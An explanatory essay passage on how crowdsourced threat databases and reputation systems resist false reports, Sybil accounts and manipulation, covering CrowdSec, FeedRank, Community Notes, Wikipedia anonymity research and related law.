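There is also at least one doubtful case. In *Block ip packages.sury.org* (2023), a thread on CrowdSec's forum, a user complains that his servers can no longer download updates for the programming language PHP. One of the download site's three addresses was on CrowdSec's community blocklist. Someone replied that CrowdSec received a handful of reports about the address every day, and that a VPN service also seemed to use it. The address may therefore have been a source of both attacks and legitimate updates, so whether the listing was a false positive depends on the definition.

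Research on similar systems gives some reason for doubt. *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* rebuilt two systems in which organisations pool their alerts to predict future attackers. Pooling predicted more attacks but also produced many false positives. CrowdSec's system was not one of the two, and it has much stricter requirements for listing an address.

A proper test would need a large sample. If testers checked 3,000 random entries and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below one in 1,000, but a list of 50,000 addresses could still contain up to 50 harmless ones. This check would measure only ordinary errors. To learn how well the system resists poisoning, testers would have to try to poison it, with the company's permission and using their own address.

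### Newcomers and stolen accounts

Every trust system needs a starting score for reporters with no record. The simple formula gives a newcomer 0.5, so an attacker whose score has fallen below that can raise it by opening a new account. Zheleva and colleagues start new users at 0, which removes this advantage but also gives no weight to reports from honest newcomers.

The system ignores new users for longer when rewards are smaller. A new user needs at least 22 rewarded days to reach a trust threshold of 0.9 if α, which sets the reward size, is 0.1, but only 4 if α is 0.5. Small rewards worked best against malicious users in the simulation, but they also make honest newcomers wait longest.

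Most honest users would take far longer than the minimum, because few people report spam every day. In the tests on real data, the researchers also rewarded only the first person to report each spam message. This favors spammers, who know when their own spam will arrive and can report it before anyone else. Zheleva and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding a random selection of the early reporters.

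CrowdSec's six-month rule is much stricter. A company that installs the software after a break-in can protect its own server immediately, but its reports won't help get an address listed for half a year. A server with few visitors may take even longer to build a useful record because it detects fewer attacks. CrowdSec also deliberately leaves out attackers who hit only one or two machines, because it considers them irrelevant to its other users. The first victims of a new, narrowly targeted attack are therefore unlikely to get a warning onto the list, even if their reports are honest.

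A repository could shorten the wait by having employees check a newcomer's first reports. It could also give more initial trust to newcomers who have some other record. Zheleva and colleagues mention the age of an email account and the amount of mail it sends and receives. Both are harder to fake quickly than a new registration, though an attacker can buy old accounts.

An attacker who steals an account doesn't have to wait to build a record, because the record belongs to the account, not the person using it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has warned that reputations will become more attractive targets as they become more valuable. Prakash told Haskins that spammers were already sending mail through infected computers in respected networks. He considered this a more ominous threat than spammers who hide their identity and doubted that identity checks could stop it.

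An attacker could exploit a stolen record in the same way. If he takes over a server that has run CrowdSec's engine honestly for a year, he may be able to use its record at once. CrowdSec checks whether other users have reported an engine, which would help if he also used the server for attacks, but not if he used it only to send false reports. A sudden change in what the engine reports might give him away. The engine would then lose trust, and the server's owner would have to rebuild its record after removing the intruder.

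### Ranking whole feeds

A company choosing between threat feeds usually can't see the individual reporters, but it can compare the feeds. *FeedRank* (Meier, Gugelmann and colleagues, 2018) argues that a dishonest provider can easily manipulate simple measures, such as a feed's size or how often it changes, by adding and removing entries.

FeedRank instead compares which feeds list an address first and which list it later. If feed A has 20 entries and 10 of them later appear in feed B, then B has confirmed 50 per cent of A's entries. FeedRank draws a link from B to A with that strength and applies a version of PageRank, the formula that AuthRank uses for documents. A feed gets a high score if other high-scoring feeds confirm many of its entries. FeedRank combines this score with a second measure, the share of all known addresses that the feed was the first to list.

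Meier and colleagues collected 27 free feeds every hour for almost 12 days in 2017, then added two fake ones. The first listed 50,000 random addresses each hour, and the second copied the two best feeds an hour late. The simple measures ranked the random feed first and the copying feed third, while FeedRank ranked them 16th and 20th.

That is a large improvement, but the random feed still ranked above about a dozen real ones. It did well on the second measure because nobody else had listed its addresses. When the researchers ranked feeds only by how often others confirmed their entries, it came last. They therefore recommend excluding the feeds with the fewest confirmations before comparing how many new addresses each one contributes.

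FeedRank has no independent record of which addresses were malicious, so it is circular too. It treats a copied entry as a confirmed one. If Kaspersky's planted detections had been entries in a feed, the companies that copied them would have made the feed look fast and accurate. The method also favours feeds whose subjects overlap. Li and colleagues found that most listed addresses appeared in only one feed of their kind, so a specialist feed could be right about nearly everything and still receive few confirmations.

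FeedRank ranks each feed as a whole, so users of a highly ranked feed can still receive a false entry. Meier and colleagues chose this approach partly for speed, since waiting for several feeds to confirm each address would delay warnings.

They also acknowledge that an attacker running many feeds could raise the feeds' scores by listing the same invented addresses in them at different times. They consider this impractical because the user chooses which feeds to compare and is unlikely to include many from the same attacker. The user could also look for groups of feeds with unusually similar contents, but one such group in the researchers' own data contained seven real feeds from different providers, so similarity alone would not identify the dishonest ones.

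## When one attacker controls many accounts

One attacker can build good records on many accounts at once and then use them all against the same target. The people behind the Orangemoody scheme on Wikipedia ran at least 381 accounts. How well counting reporters protects a database therefore depends on how hard it is for one person to pass as several.

### Why an open system can't rule out fake accounts

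Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gives the standard result on attackers who control many accounts. A system that deals with strangers over a network receives only their messages, which don't show who controls each account. Unless a trusted authority confirms that each account belongs to a different person or machine, the system has to set a test that one machine could not pass for several accounts at once.

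Suppose anyone opening an account on a website must solve a computing puzzle within a minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest honest member's laptop. An attacker whose computers are 200 times as fast as that laptop can solve 200 puzzles in that minute and open 200 accounts. If people solve the puzzle one at a time as they register, he doesn't need fast computers, because he can use the same machine to open one account after another, without limit.

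Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one attacker from controlling many accounts. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accepted accounts can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. And if members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with a single ordinary machine can show a different name to each group of three members. With 900 honest members, he can end up with 300 accounts.

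Without a central authority, a system can keep out fake accounts only if all participants have nearly equal computing resources, everyone tests all the accounts at the same time, and each newcomer has more participants vouching for it than there are dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system. His proof also assumes a network that always delivers messages, which makes defense easier than it is on the real internet.

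Having a central operator helps a threat database resist this attack only if the operator can tell who is behind each account. An email address proves little, because most providers will give one person several. Some systems tell members apart by IP address, so they rely on the organisations that allocate those addresses. Douceur warns that an unrelated technical change, such as a proposed privacy feature for IP addresses, can remove this protection without anyone noticing.

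### Why newcomers have to pay

Free accounts also let somebody with a bad record start again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) studies this with a game that pairs players at random in each round. Each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get one point each, and two cheats get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets two points, and the cooperator loses one. Everyone can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

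In Friedman and Resnick's game, if players had to keep their names, they could punish each cheat in the next round, and almost everyone would cooperate. If they can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. The players can prevent this only by making newcomers worse off than members in good standing, so that a good name is worth keeping. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it as part of what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues."

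They prove that no stable arrangement does much better, provided that the population is large and a few players are malicious or make mistakes. If a tenth of the players leave in each round and newcomers replace them, the best possible average score is about

1 − 0.1/(2 − 0.1) = 0.95,

compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. The players could spare newcomers by agreeing that everyone will stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would ruin the game for all of them.

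The argument about returning under a new name also applies to reporting IP addresses, although reporting is not much like this game. CrowdSec's six-month wait and the zero trust that Zheleva and colleagues give new users are both forms of dues. They also slow down Sybil attacks because they apply to every account an attacker creates.

Charging newcomers a fee instead would let the database trust them immediately, but a fee high enough to deter a rich attacker would keep out some honest volunteers. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single free pseudonym that nobody can replace, which again requires a trusted authority to issue it.

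### Limiting the total damage

A database that can't keep fake accounts out may still limit the harm they do. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a method called the influence limiter, designed for systems that recommend books or films. It records how far each rating moved the system's prediction. When the person who received the recommendation later rates the item, the limiter works out whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. An account gains credit for improving predictions and loses it for worsening them, and its credit caps the damage it can do.

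Each account starts with a credit of *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage the operator will accept. Suppose a threat feed measures damage as how far an estimate moves from the truth, and sets *c* at 0.3 and *n* at 100. Each new account then has a credit of 0.003. The feed estimates a 0.1 probability that a harmless online shop is malicious, and it blocks anything above 0.5. An attacker who accuses the shop from 100 new accounts can raise the estimate to at most 0.4, so the shop stays online. The attacker would need 134 accounts to get it blocked.

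In this simplified version, an account can at best double its credit with each useful report. An honest newcomer would therefore need nine useful reports to go from 0.003 to a credit of 1, which is enough to move any estimate all the way. If the operator wanted to withstand 10,000 fake accounts, the newcomer would need 16. Similarly, in the general theorem, the information that the limiter discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*/*c*. Resnick and Sami prove that in the worst case no equally robust system can do substantially better. They conclude that a system could withstand unlimited fake accounts only by ignoring everyone.

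The limiter is better than the trust scores in the previous section at resisting attackers who repeat what others have reported. Reporting a machine that everybody has already reported earns almost no credit, because it barely changes the estimate. But an attacker can still earn credit with early, accurate reports, perhaps about machines he controls himself, and use it later. The theorem guarantees only that the harm he does will not exceed the good he has done by more than *c*. This guarantee is of little value to a hospital if the good consisted of identifying a few minor scanners slightly sooner.

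The method also needs a reliable verdict on at least some items after the ratings arrive. A film recommender gets this from the viewer, but a threat feed would have to get it from employees or honeypots. The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating, not any damage a false rating does by distorting later predictions.

### Starting from one trusted rater

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) shows that a database can need very little trusted information to make use of a crowd of strangers. Its method sorts online comments into abusive and acceptable posts using ratings from people of unknown reliability. The operator has to know of only one rater who is right more than half the time.

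The method first divides the comments into two groups by finding those that get similar ratings from the same people. The ratings alone don't reveal which group is the abuse, because a crowd that is usually right and a crowd that is usually wrong can produce the same pattern. So if the trusted rater marked most of one group as abuse, the method labels that whole group as abuse, including the comments she never saw.

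The rater doesn't need to be very accurate, but a less accurate one has to judge more comments. For 95 per cent confidence, one condition of the proof requires her to judge about 880 comments if she is right 60 per cent of the time and about 55 if she is right 90 per cent of the time. The proof also requires a large crowd whose members make mistakes independently.

The crowd's reliability matters too. The method measures a rater's competence as

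(2ψ − 1)²,

where ψ is the probability that the rater is right. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has a competence of 0.64, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time has only 0.04. A person who guesses has none. A troll who always gives the wrong answer has a competence of 1, because the method learns to reverse his ratings.

Attackers who coordinate their ratings do more damage. According to the theorem, they can add up to

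6 × (attackers / honest raters) / (average competence of honest raters)

to the share of comments that the method gets wrong. With honest raters who are right 90 per cent of the time and one attacker for every 100 of them, this is about 9 percentage points. With one attacker for every ten, it is 94 points, so the guarantee is worthless. These are worst cases, and real attacks might do much less harm, but a Sybil attacker could easily reach one account in ten.

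The bound also gets worse when people rate only some of the items. If each person rates a tenth of them, the error limit for an honest crowd is ten times as high. Most reporters to a threat database see only a tiny share of the world's attacks, so the theorem's guarantee would be very weak for them.

### An honest minority

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a method that tolerates a dishonest majority of raters, even if they coordinate and know exactly how the honest raters behave. The method requires the operator to judge a small random sample of the items personally.

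Suppose 20 per cent of the raters are honest. They roughly agree about which items are best, so their ratings form one large cluster. The attackers can form clusters too, but there can be at most five clusters of that size in total. The operator compares each cluster with its own judgements of the sample and keeps the one that fits best. Without the sample, the operator couldn't tell which cluster was genuine, because attackers could copy the honest raters' behaviour precisely but apply it to the wrong items. The operator judges the sample after everyone else has finished, so that the attackers can't adapt to it.

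By the theorem, there is a 99 per cent probability that the items selected this way will on average be almost as good as the best possible selection. The number of items the operator has to check does not grow with the size of the crowd. To halve the permitted shortfall in quality, the operator needs about four times as many checks, and each rater must supply 16 times as many ratings.

Fake accounts still make the job harder because they reduce the share of accounts that are honest. The number of ratings required from each person rises with the cube of the factor by which that share falls. If an attacker opens enough accounts to cut the honest share from 20 to 2 per cent, a tenfold fall, the theorem requires 1,000 times as many ratings from each person.

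The guarantee fits threat data badly for two reasons. It requires the operator to assign items to raters at random, but people who report attacks choose what to report, so an attacker can use all his accounts on the same target. It also concerns average quality, which a single false entry would hardly change.

### Counting viewpoints instead of accounts

Another approach uses relationships between people, which are harder to create than accounts. *Solidago* (2022), a collective scoring system, starts with a set of trusted users and extends trust from them to others as users vouch for one another. It also limits how much any one participant can affect the result. Douceur's objection to vouching doesn't apply in the same way here, because the vouching starts with people the operator has already identified.

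In Community Notes, on the social network X, contributors write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems. Publishing a false note is much like falsely accusing the post, and suppressing an accurate note is much like falsely clearing it.

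Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the formula. It predicts each rating as

μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note).

The baseline μ is how favourable ratings tend to be overall. The second term is how generous the rater is, and the third is how helpful the note is. The last term is high when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint value is between −0.5 and 0.5.

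For example, take a baseline of 0.17, the value the algorithm found in X's own data. Suppose all raters are equally generous, with *i*(rater) = 0, and have viewpoints of either +1 (side A) or −1 (side B). The best fit gives a note a helpfulness equal to the average of the two sides' mean ratings, minus 0.17. The note's viewpoint is half of the difference between side A's mean rating and side B's (A minus B).

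| Ratings | Side A's mean | Side B's mean | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from A say helpful, 20 from B say not helpful | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | No |
| The same, plus 900 fake accounts on side A | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | No |
| The same as the first row, plus 4 fake accounts on side B | 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 80 per cent of each side say helpful | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0 | Yes |

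In a simple vote, the 900 accounts would have raised the note's approval from 83 to 98 per cent. Here they have no effect, because side A already liked the note. But four accounts that previously rated like side B are enough to publish the note if they vote for it. The real system is harder to manipulate, because it lowers the scores of notes with few ratings and has other safeguards against coordinated raters.

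### Attacks on Community Notes

An attacker can make an account appear to belong to one side by rating other notes the way that side does. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) finds that coordinated groups can use this method to fake agreement between opposing sides in the core formula. It notes that they need to understand the platform's users and rating patterns, which makes this harder than adding fake votes. X publishes its code and rating data, so a careful attacker can study them. The paper also estimates how much effort manipulation takes, as a basis for X's additional safeguards.

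Truong and colleagues studied attackers with the opposite aim, who try to keep accurate notes from appearing. They ran X's published algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. When about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down every helpful note, the system published no helpful notes at all. The algorithm normally removes raters who disagree too often with its decisions, but this many bad raters changed the decisions, so it no longer detected them. Like Cloudmark's trust scores, this check is circular because it measures raters against decisions that their own ratings influence.

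A coordinated group that attacked only one side's notes had to be larger, at about 20 per cent of raters. At that size, it suppressed all of that side's helpful notes and left the other side's alone. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate one side's notes, as few as 5 per cent of raters could suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes.

The danger to X as a whole is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. X's data from June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 5 per cent would be about 58,000 accounts. The simulation also used artificial raters that followed the formula's own assumptions, not the behaviour of real people. But it spread the attackers randomly across notes, whereas a real attacker can send every account to one note. The typical note gets so few ratings that a dozen accounts could supply a large share of them.

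Even without attackers and under the most favourable conditions, the formula left 30 to 40 per cent of helpful notes unpublished in the large simulations. This fell to about 1 per cent when every simulated rater rated every note, so missing ratings seem to cause much of the problem. Requiring agreement between opposing sides makes false notes harder to publish, but it also delays many accurate ones or leaves them unpublished. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X published 8.3 per cent of submitted notes, after an average of 26 hours, according to figures cited by Truong and colleagues.

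### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write Community Notes, but only humans can rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a 2025 proposal, had recommended this arrangement. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report on the results in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). They built the largest of these programs, the Community Writer, which wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of published ones in June 2026.

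Each AI writer needs an account with a verified email address and phone number. It must then pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before people see any of them. For example, at least 95 per cent of the notes must have working links. After that, X sets a daily limit based on the writer's score, which is the number of published notes minus rejected ones, as a share of the notes that enough people have rated. A writer with a score of 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500. These rules make it difficult to flood the raters with bad notes from one account, and the phone check makes it harder to open more accounts.

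In an independent trial reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used their own program to write 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes as helpful more often, centrists by about 10 percentage points. But X published 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI notes usually appeared later and got fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51), so their lower publication rate doesn't show that they were worse.

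Nobody in that trial was trying to mislead, and the raters' comments suggest they valued neutral language and good sources. An attacker's model could also use neutral language and perhaps make weak sources look good. Agreement between opposing sides is evidence that a note isn't partisan, but both sides can believe the same falsehood. Still, a study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

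The volunteers' time is now the scarcest resource. A note effectively needs about ten ratings before X can publish it, and 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer. The Community Writer therefore deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest that they will fail. It can do this after five ratings, or after three or four if the predicted chance of failure is very high. This saves effort but might also give an attacker an easy way to suppress a note. A few accounts with suitable viewpoints could rate an accurate note as unhelpful within minutes, and the program might withdraw it before honest raters arrived. The program takes raters' viewpoints into account, which should make this harder if the attacker's accounts all seem to be on one side.

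### Is there an equivalent for threat reports?

In threat data, the closest equivalent to a contributor's viewpoint is the network a report comes from. But an attacker can rent machines on many networks, so a rule like CrowdSec's makes each additional account more expensive but doesn't show that different people control the accounts.

An attacker can fake different viewpoints too, but they give the operator more information. Two political opponents have reasons to contradict each other, so their agreement is informative. Two server owners in different countries usually have no such disagreement. If only one of them reports an address, it is most likely because the attacker using that address never visited the other's server.

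Most threat databases also collect only reports of harm. The Community Notes formula gets a lot of information from people who rate a note as unhelpful, whereas few people report that an address is harmless. A database could invite such reports, or count ordinary visits to a website as weak evidence in its favour, but the attacker could fake those too. Because so few addresses appear on more than one list, there might also be too little shared data to work out how reporters relate to one another.

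Diversity in how reporters detected the attack may be more useful. A spam filter, a decoy server and an analyst who ran the malicious file provide different evidence, and an attacker would need more than extra rented servers to fake all three. Operators could also give more weight to agreement between a company and its competitors, at least when neither side gains from the accusation. Both ideas require the operator to know more about reporters than their account names, and neither has a proof like the ones above. Waiting 26 hours for agreement would also be too long for many malware warnings.

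All of these systems need something besides the reports to protect them. The influence limiter works only if fees, waiting periods or proof that each account belongs to a different person keep an attacker below the number of accounts it was set up to handle. It also needs later verdicts that the operator can trust. The methods of Ghosh and colleagues and Steinhardt and colleagues need a trusted rater or a sample of trusted checks. Solidago and Community Notes rely on social relationships or disagreements that an attacker can't easily imitate. For a threat database, trusted checks are probably the easiest to obtain, since its staff already investigate complaints. Some of those checks should go to accusations that would do serious harm if they were false, because a random sample will rarely include an attacker's only target.

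## Contributor anonymity and verification

Sybil attacks would be much harder if each account had to be proven to belong to a different person. But contributors would have to reveal their identities, and some of the most useful contributors have good reasons not to.

### Who needs anonymity, and what verification adds

A company that reports an attack on itself may reveal that the attack succeeded. Customers might then sue, and regulators might investigate. A researcher who publishes the addresses of a criminal group's servers costs the group money, and the group may retaliate if it learns who did it.

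Wikipedia's volunteers face similar risks. In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology* (2025), a British High Court case, a volunteer known in court as BLN, who has made almost 140,000 edits, gave evidence of threats against Wikipedia's administrators, including BLN, on websites that target them. BLN feared that compulsory identity checks would force editors to either give up some of their work or risk their safety if the data leaked. The Record's *Wikipedia's operator loses challenge to UK Online Safety Act rules* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation also warns of lawsuits and of imprisonment by authoritarian governments.

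Verification has advantages too. An attacker who needs a different passport or company registration for every account has to pay for each one. Bans last longer because a banned person can't easily register again. The victim of a malicious report can find out whom to sue. The operator can also look for a motive, and treat an accusation against an online shop with more suspicion if the accuser runs a competing shop.

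Whether an identity check is worthwhile depends on which contributors it drives away. Suppose a database has 1,000 honest reporters and 50 fake accounts, and a check drives away 300 honest reporters and 40 fakes. Fake accounts fall from 4.8 to 1.4 per cent of the total. But the database also loses the reports of 300 honest people, and because feeds overlap so little, other contributors may not replace those reports. The people with the most to fear would probably leave first, and they may know the most about dangerous groups.

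### What anonymous editors contributed to Wikipedia

Wikipedia has tried to block edits made through Tor since 2005, but for years some still got through. In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019) identified 11,363 such edits made to English Wikipedia between 2007 and March 2018. They matched the IP addresses of unregistered editors with records of Tor's exit servers, then compared the edits with equal-sized groups of edits that other people made in the same months. They also judged more than 800 edits from each group by hand, without seeing who made them.

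| | Tor users | Other unregistered editors | New accounts' first edits | Established accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article edits reverted, to 2013 | 41% | 30% | 35% | 6% |
| Article edits reverted, after 2013 | 28% | 25% | 30% | 6% |
| Edits judged harmless or useful | 70% | 72% | 65% | 93% |

Arguments between editors explain much of the early difference in reverts. About 15 per cent of the Tor edits reverted somebody else's work, compared with 4 per cent of other unregistered edits, and fewer than a third of those Tor reverts survived. Of the Tor edits that were not reverts, 64 per cent survived, almost the same share as for new accounts.

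Tor did help some people break the rules. Wikipedia forbids editors from making more than three reverts to a page in 24 hours, but a Tor user can switch to a new address and continue. Tran and colleagues found 30 clear violations among the Tor edits and 13 in the other three groups combined. When they treated all Tor addresses as one person, they found 102 possible violations.

The sample may not represent the people the block kept out, because those who get past a block may be unusually committed to Wikipedia, or may be banned editors with a grudge. Some reverts may also have reflected suspicion of Tor itself. Of the 2,124 reverts with a stated reason, 162 mentioned something like a proxy or a ban. A companion study, *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019), found that many Tor users' edits fitted Wikipedia's norms, although a lack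 of trust led to disorder in several places.

The largest gap in the table is between established accounts and everyone else. Wikipedia doesn't check the legal identity of established users either. Each has a pseudonym, a lasting name that carries a record but isn't publicly tied to a legal identity. The results suggest that a record matters more than a real name, though part of the gap must come from bad editors being blocked or giving up before they become established.

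The study is a weaker guide to threat reports, because reviewers can't judge those just by reading them. Checking anonymous edits took effort even on Wikipedia. Tran and colleagues tried Wikipedia's scoring software on 847 of the Tor edits they had judged by hand. At the setting recommended for human review, the software would have sent patrollers 520 edits, about three-fifths of the sample. Of these, 206 were damaging, about four-fifths of all the damaging edits in the sample.

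### From open reporting to public rankings

The threat-sharing project abuse.ch, which runs URLhaus, has moved towards more identification of contributors. Its founder, Roman Hussy, launched ThreatFox, a database of threat indicators, in early 2021. It required no registration, and contributors could remain anonymous. According to PortSwigger's *Abuse.ch creator launches ThreatFox, a platform for sharing malware indicators of compromise*, Hussy chose this approach because similar platforms required registration, so people posted indicators on Twitter or GitHub instead, where software often couldn't collect them easily.

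ThreatFox also awarded five credits for each valid indicator and planned that good contributors might become "Trusted Reporters", whose submissions would skip further vetting. A site must be able to recognise a returning account to give it this status, so even this open system needed pseudonyms for its most trusted members. An attacker who earned the status could have submitted false reports without review.

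By November 2024, abuse.ch required a login for uploads. Its *Community First* (2024) announced that people who downloaded data automatically would also have to log in from June 30, 2025. The stated reason was that a small share of users, most of whom contributed nothing, sent so many queries that the platforms often stopped responding.

Users log in through an account with X, LinkedIn, Google or GitHub. The project asks them to connect at least two of these, so they keep their access if one company's login service shuts down. A login shows that somebody controls an account at another company, but not who that person is or whether they control ten more. An attacker can open several such accounts or buy them on the black markets that Bursztein described.

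The login still lets the operator ban uploaders. Spamhaus's answers about abuse.ch say that the project vets MalwareBazaar, its collection of malware samples, manually and relies on researchers and users to report unacceptable files. It then removes the files and bans the person who uploaded them. That person may be able to return with a different GitHub account, but loses any record the old one had.

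In July 2026, abuse.ch (2026) added public profiles, badges and a list of its top ten contributors. The list ranks people by the number of submissions in the previous 30 days, according to abuse.ch's *about the community hub*. Contributors earn badges for reaching 10 contributions, 100 and so on up to 100,000. They also earn badges for making at least five a month over a long period, so 30 submissions are enough for the six-month badge.

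Public recognition may encourage volunteers, but the ranking measures how many reports they submit, so using it to judge reliability would favour people who submit many easy ones. Badges for getting malicious web addresses taken down come closer to measuring results, though a host or registrar can also take down a harmless site after a false accusation. The profiles also show recent submissions, so criminals can see which contributors are reporting their servers. A pseudonym protects those contributors only if nothing else links it to them.

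### What the law protects in December 2026

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits for sharing threat data according to its rules. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Customers can still sue a company over the breach itself, and the law does little for a company that fears embarrassment.

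The US government's cyber information-sharing law has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A temporary measure extended it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The dispute has lasted more than a year. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

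Industry groups and federal officials have warned that another lapse could discourage companies from sharing, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). This is plausible, but the industry groups represent companies that benefit from the protection. Comparing sharing before, during and after the two lapses would provide better evidence than the warning, although companies might have just waited for a short lapse to end. Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to be the only obstacle. Most of the COVID-19 coalition's members contributed nothing through its main channel, and many may have had no time or nothing to report.

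The UK's Online Safety Act places its heaviest duties on "Category 1" services, which are mainly large social networks. Part 4 of the Act, *Other duties of providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services* (2023), requires these services to let adults in the UK verify their identity. The services can use any kind of check, with or without documents. Another section requires them to let adults filter out unverified users. The filter must stop unverified users from interacting with an adult's content and make the adult less likely to see theirs.

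A rule that lets verified users filter out unverified ones makes sense for somebody who receives anonymous abuse on a social network. On Wikipedia, however, many people write each article together, and the first sentence of the article on Queen Elizabeth II alone has 11 authors. A verified editor could use the filter to stop unverified volunteers from correcting their text, and a dishonest editor might verify for that reason. The digital rights group EFF argues that the rule would effectively force the Wikimedia Foundation to verify many of its contributors.

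The Foundation and BLN challenged the regulations that define Category 1 and lost in August 2025. But the judge said the decision was not permission to significantly impede Wikipedia's operations, as the Foundation's lawyer recounts in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act* (Bradley-Schmieg, 2026). On July 10, 2026, the regulator, Ofcom, told the Foundation that Wikipedia was not currently a Category 1 service.

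Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* instead puts Wikipedia on a list of "emerging" services, which have no extra duties. One route into Category 1 is to have more than 34 million monthly UK users and a system that recommends content. Services with at least 25.5 million users can go on the emerging list. Ofcom plans regular reviews (*FAQs*, 2026), so Wikipedia's position could change. The guidance on identity checks is still a draft. In its summary, *OSA categorisation*, the law firm Slaughter and May expects the final version by mid-2027.

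In India, the news agency ANI sued the Foundation in 2024 over a Wikipedia article that described accusations that the agency was a government propaganda tool. On August 20, a judge in Delhi ordered the Foundation to disclose details about the article's editors, according to the Supreme Court Observer. The Foundation appealed. *ANI Defamation Suit* (Thapliyal, 2024) reports that the two sides settled the appeal in November with an order that let the Foundation deliver court summonses to the editors itself. The Foundation did not have to disclose their identities publicly, according to Srivastava's *Delhi High Court issues summons to Wikipedia users in ANI's defamation suit*. The lawsuit was still running in March 2026.

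A shop falsely accused of spreading malware needs a legal way to identify its accuser. A company can use the same power to pursue people who have reported it truthfully. A court can eventually tell the false reports from the true ones, but a volunteer may stop contributing as soon as the summons arrives.

A host can hand over only the information it has. The Wikimedia Foundation keeps registered editors' IP addresses for only a short time. Until late 2025, English Wikipedia permanently published the IP address of anyone who edited without an account, so those editors had less privacy than registered ones. The software now gives them a temporary account, tied to a browser cookie, that lasts 90 days. Only certain trusted users can see the IP address behind it.

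These users can still connect several temporary accounts that share an address. Other readers can no longer see the address, and a vandal can get a new temporary name by deleting the cookie. Fewer people can see the technical data for registered accounts. At the time of the British judgment, 54 volunteers called checkusers had access, under a non-disclosure agreement, to find out whether one person was running several accounts.

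### A hub that hides its sources

A threat-sharing group can know who sent a report without telling its readers. For example, a bank that finds malware on its network logs in to the group's hub with an account that the staff have tied to a real company. The staff check the report, remove clues such as the names of the bank's machines, and publish the rest without the bank's name. If another member has a question, the hub passes it on to the bank. If the report turns out to be false, the staff know whom to ask and can suspend the member.

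The hub can also state how many separate members reported an address. Readers then know that three reports came from three companies, which they usually can't tell from three public lists that may have copied one another. The hub would still have to have its staff ask how each company detected the attack, because the companies could have relied on the same outside source.

Removing a name doesn't always hide the source. Imagine a group of 200 companies. One report reveals that its sender is a bank, which is true of 40 members. Another reveals that the sender operates in Denmark, true of 50, and another that it uses a certain brand of firewall, true of 40. Each report alone leaves at least 40 possible senders. But if all three carry the same pseudonym, and the characteristics are unrelated, the expected number of matching companies is only

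200 × 40/200 × 50/200 × 40/200 = 2.

A lasting pseudonym lets readers judge a contributor's record, but it also lets them combine clues from different reports to identify the contributor. The hub can reduce this risk by keeping the record private and publishing only a reliability grade with each report.

Members have to trust the hub's staff and its security, because one break-in could expose every source. They also depend on how the hub responds to a court order like the one in Delhi. An attacker could join through a real company that does little business, or break into an honest member's account. Hiding the source then helps the attacker. Readers might be suspicious if they saw that a furniture company had accused a rival's website, but they see only that a member did.

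### Members who vouch for newcomers

A group can also admit people whose legal names it doesn't know, if an existing member vouches for them. For example, a member may vouch for a researcher after years of working together under pseudonyms. The operator records who vouched for whom. If the newcomer sends false reports, the member may lose the right to vouch again.

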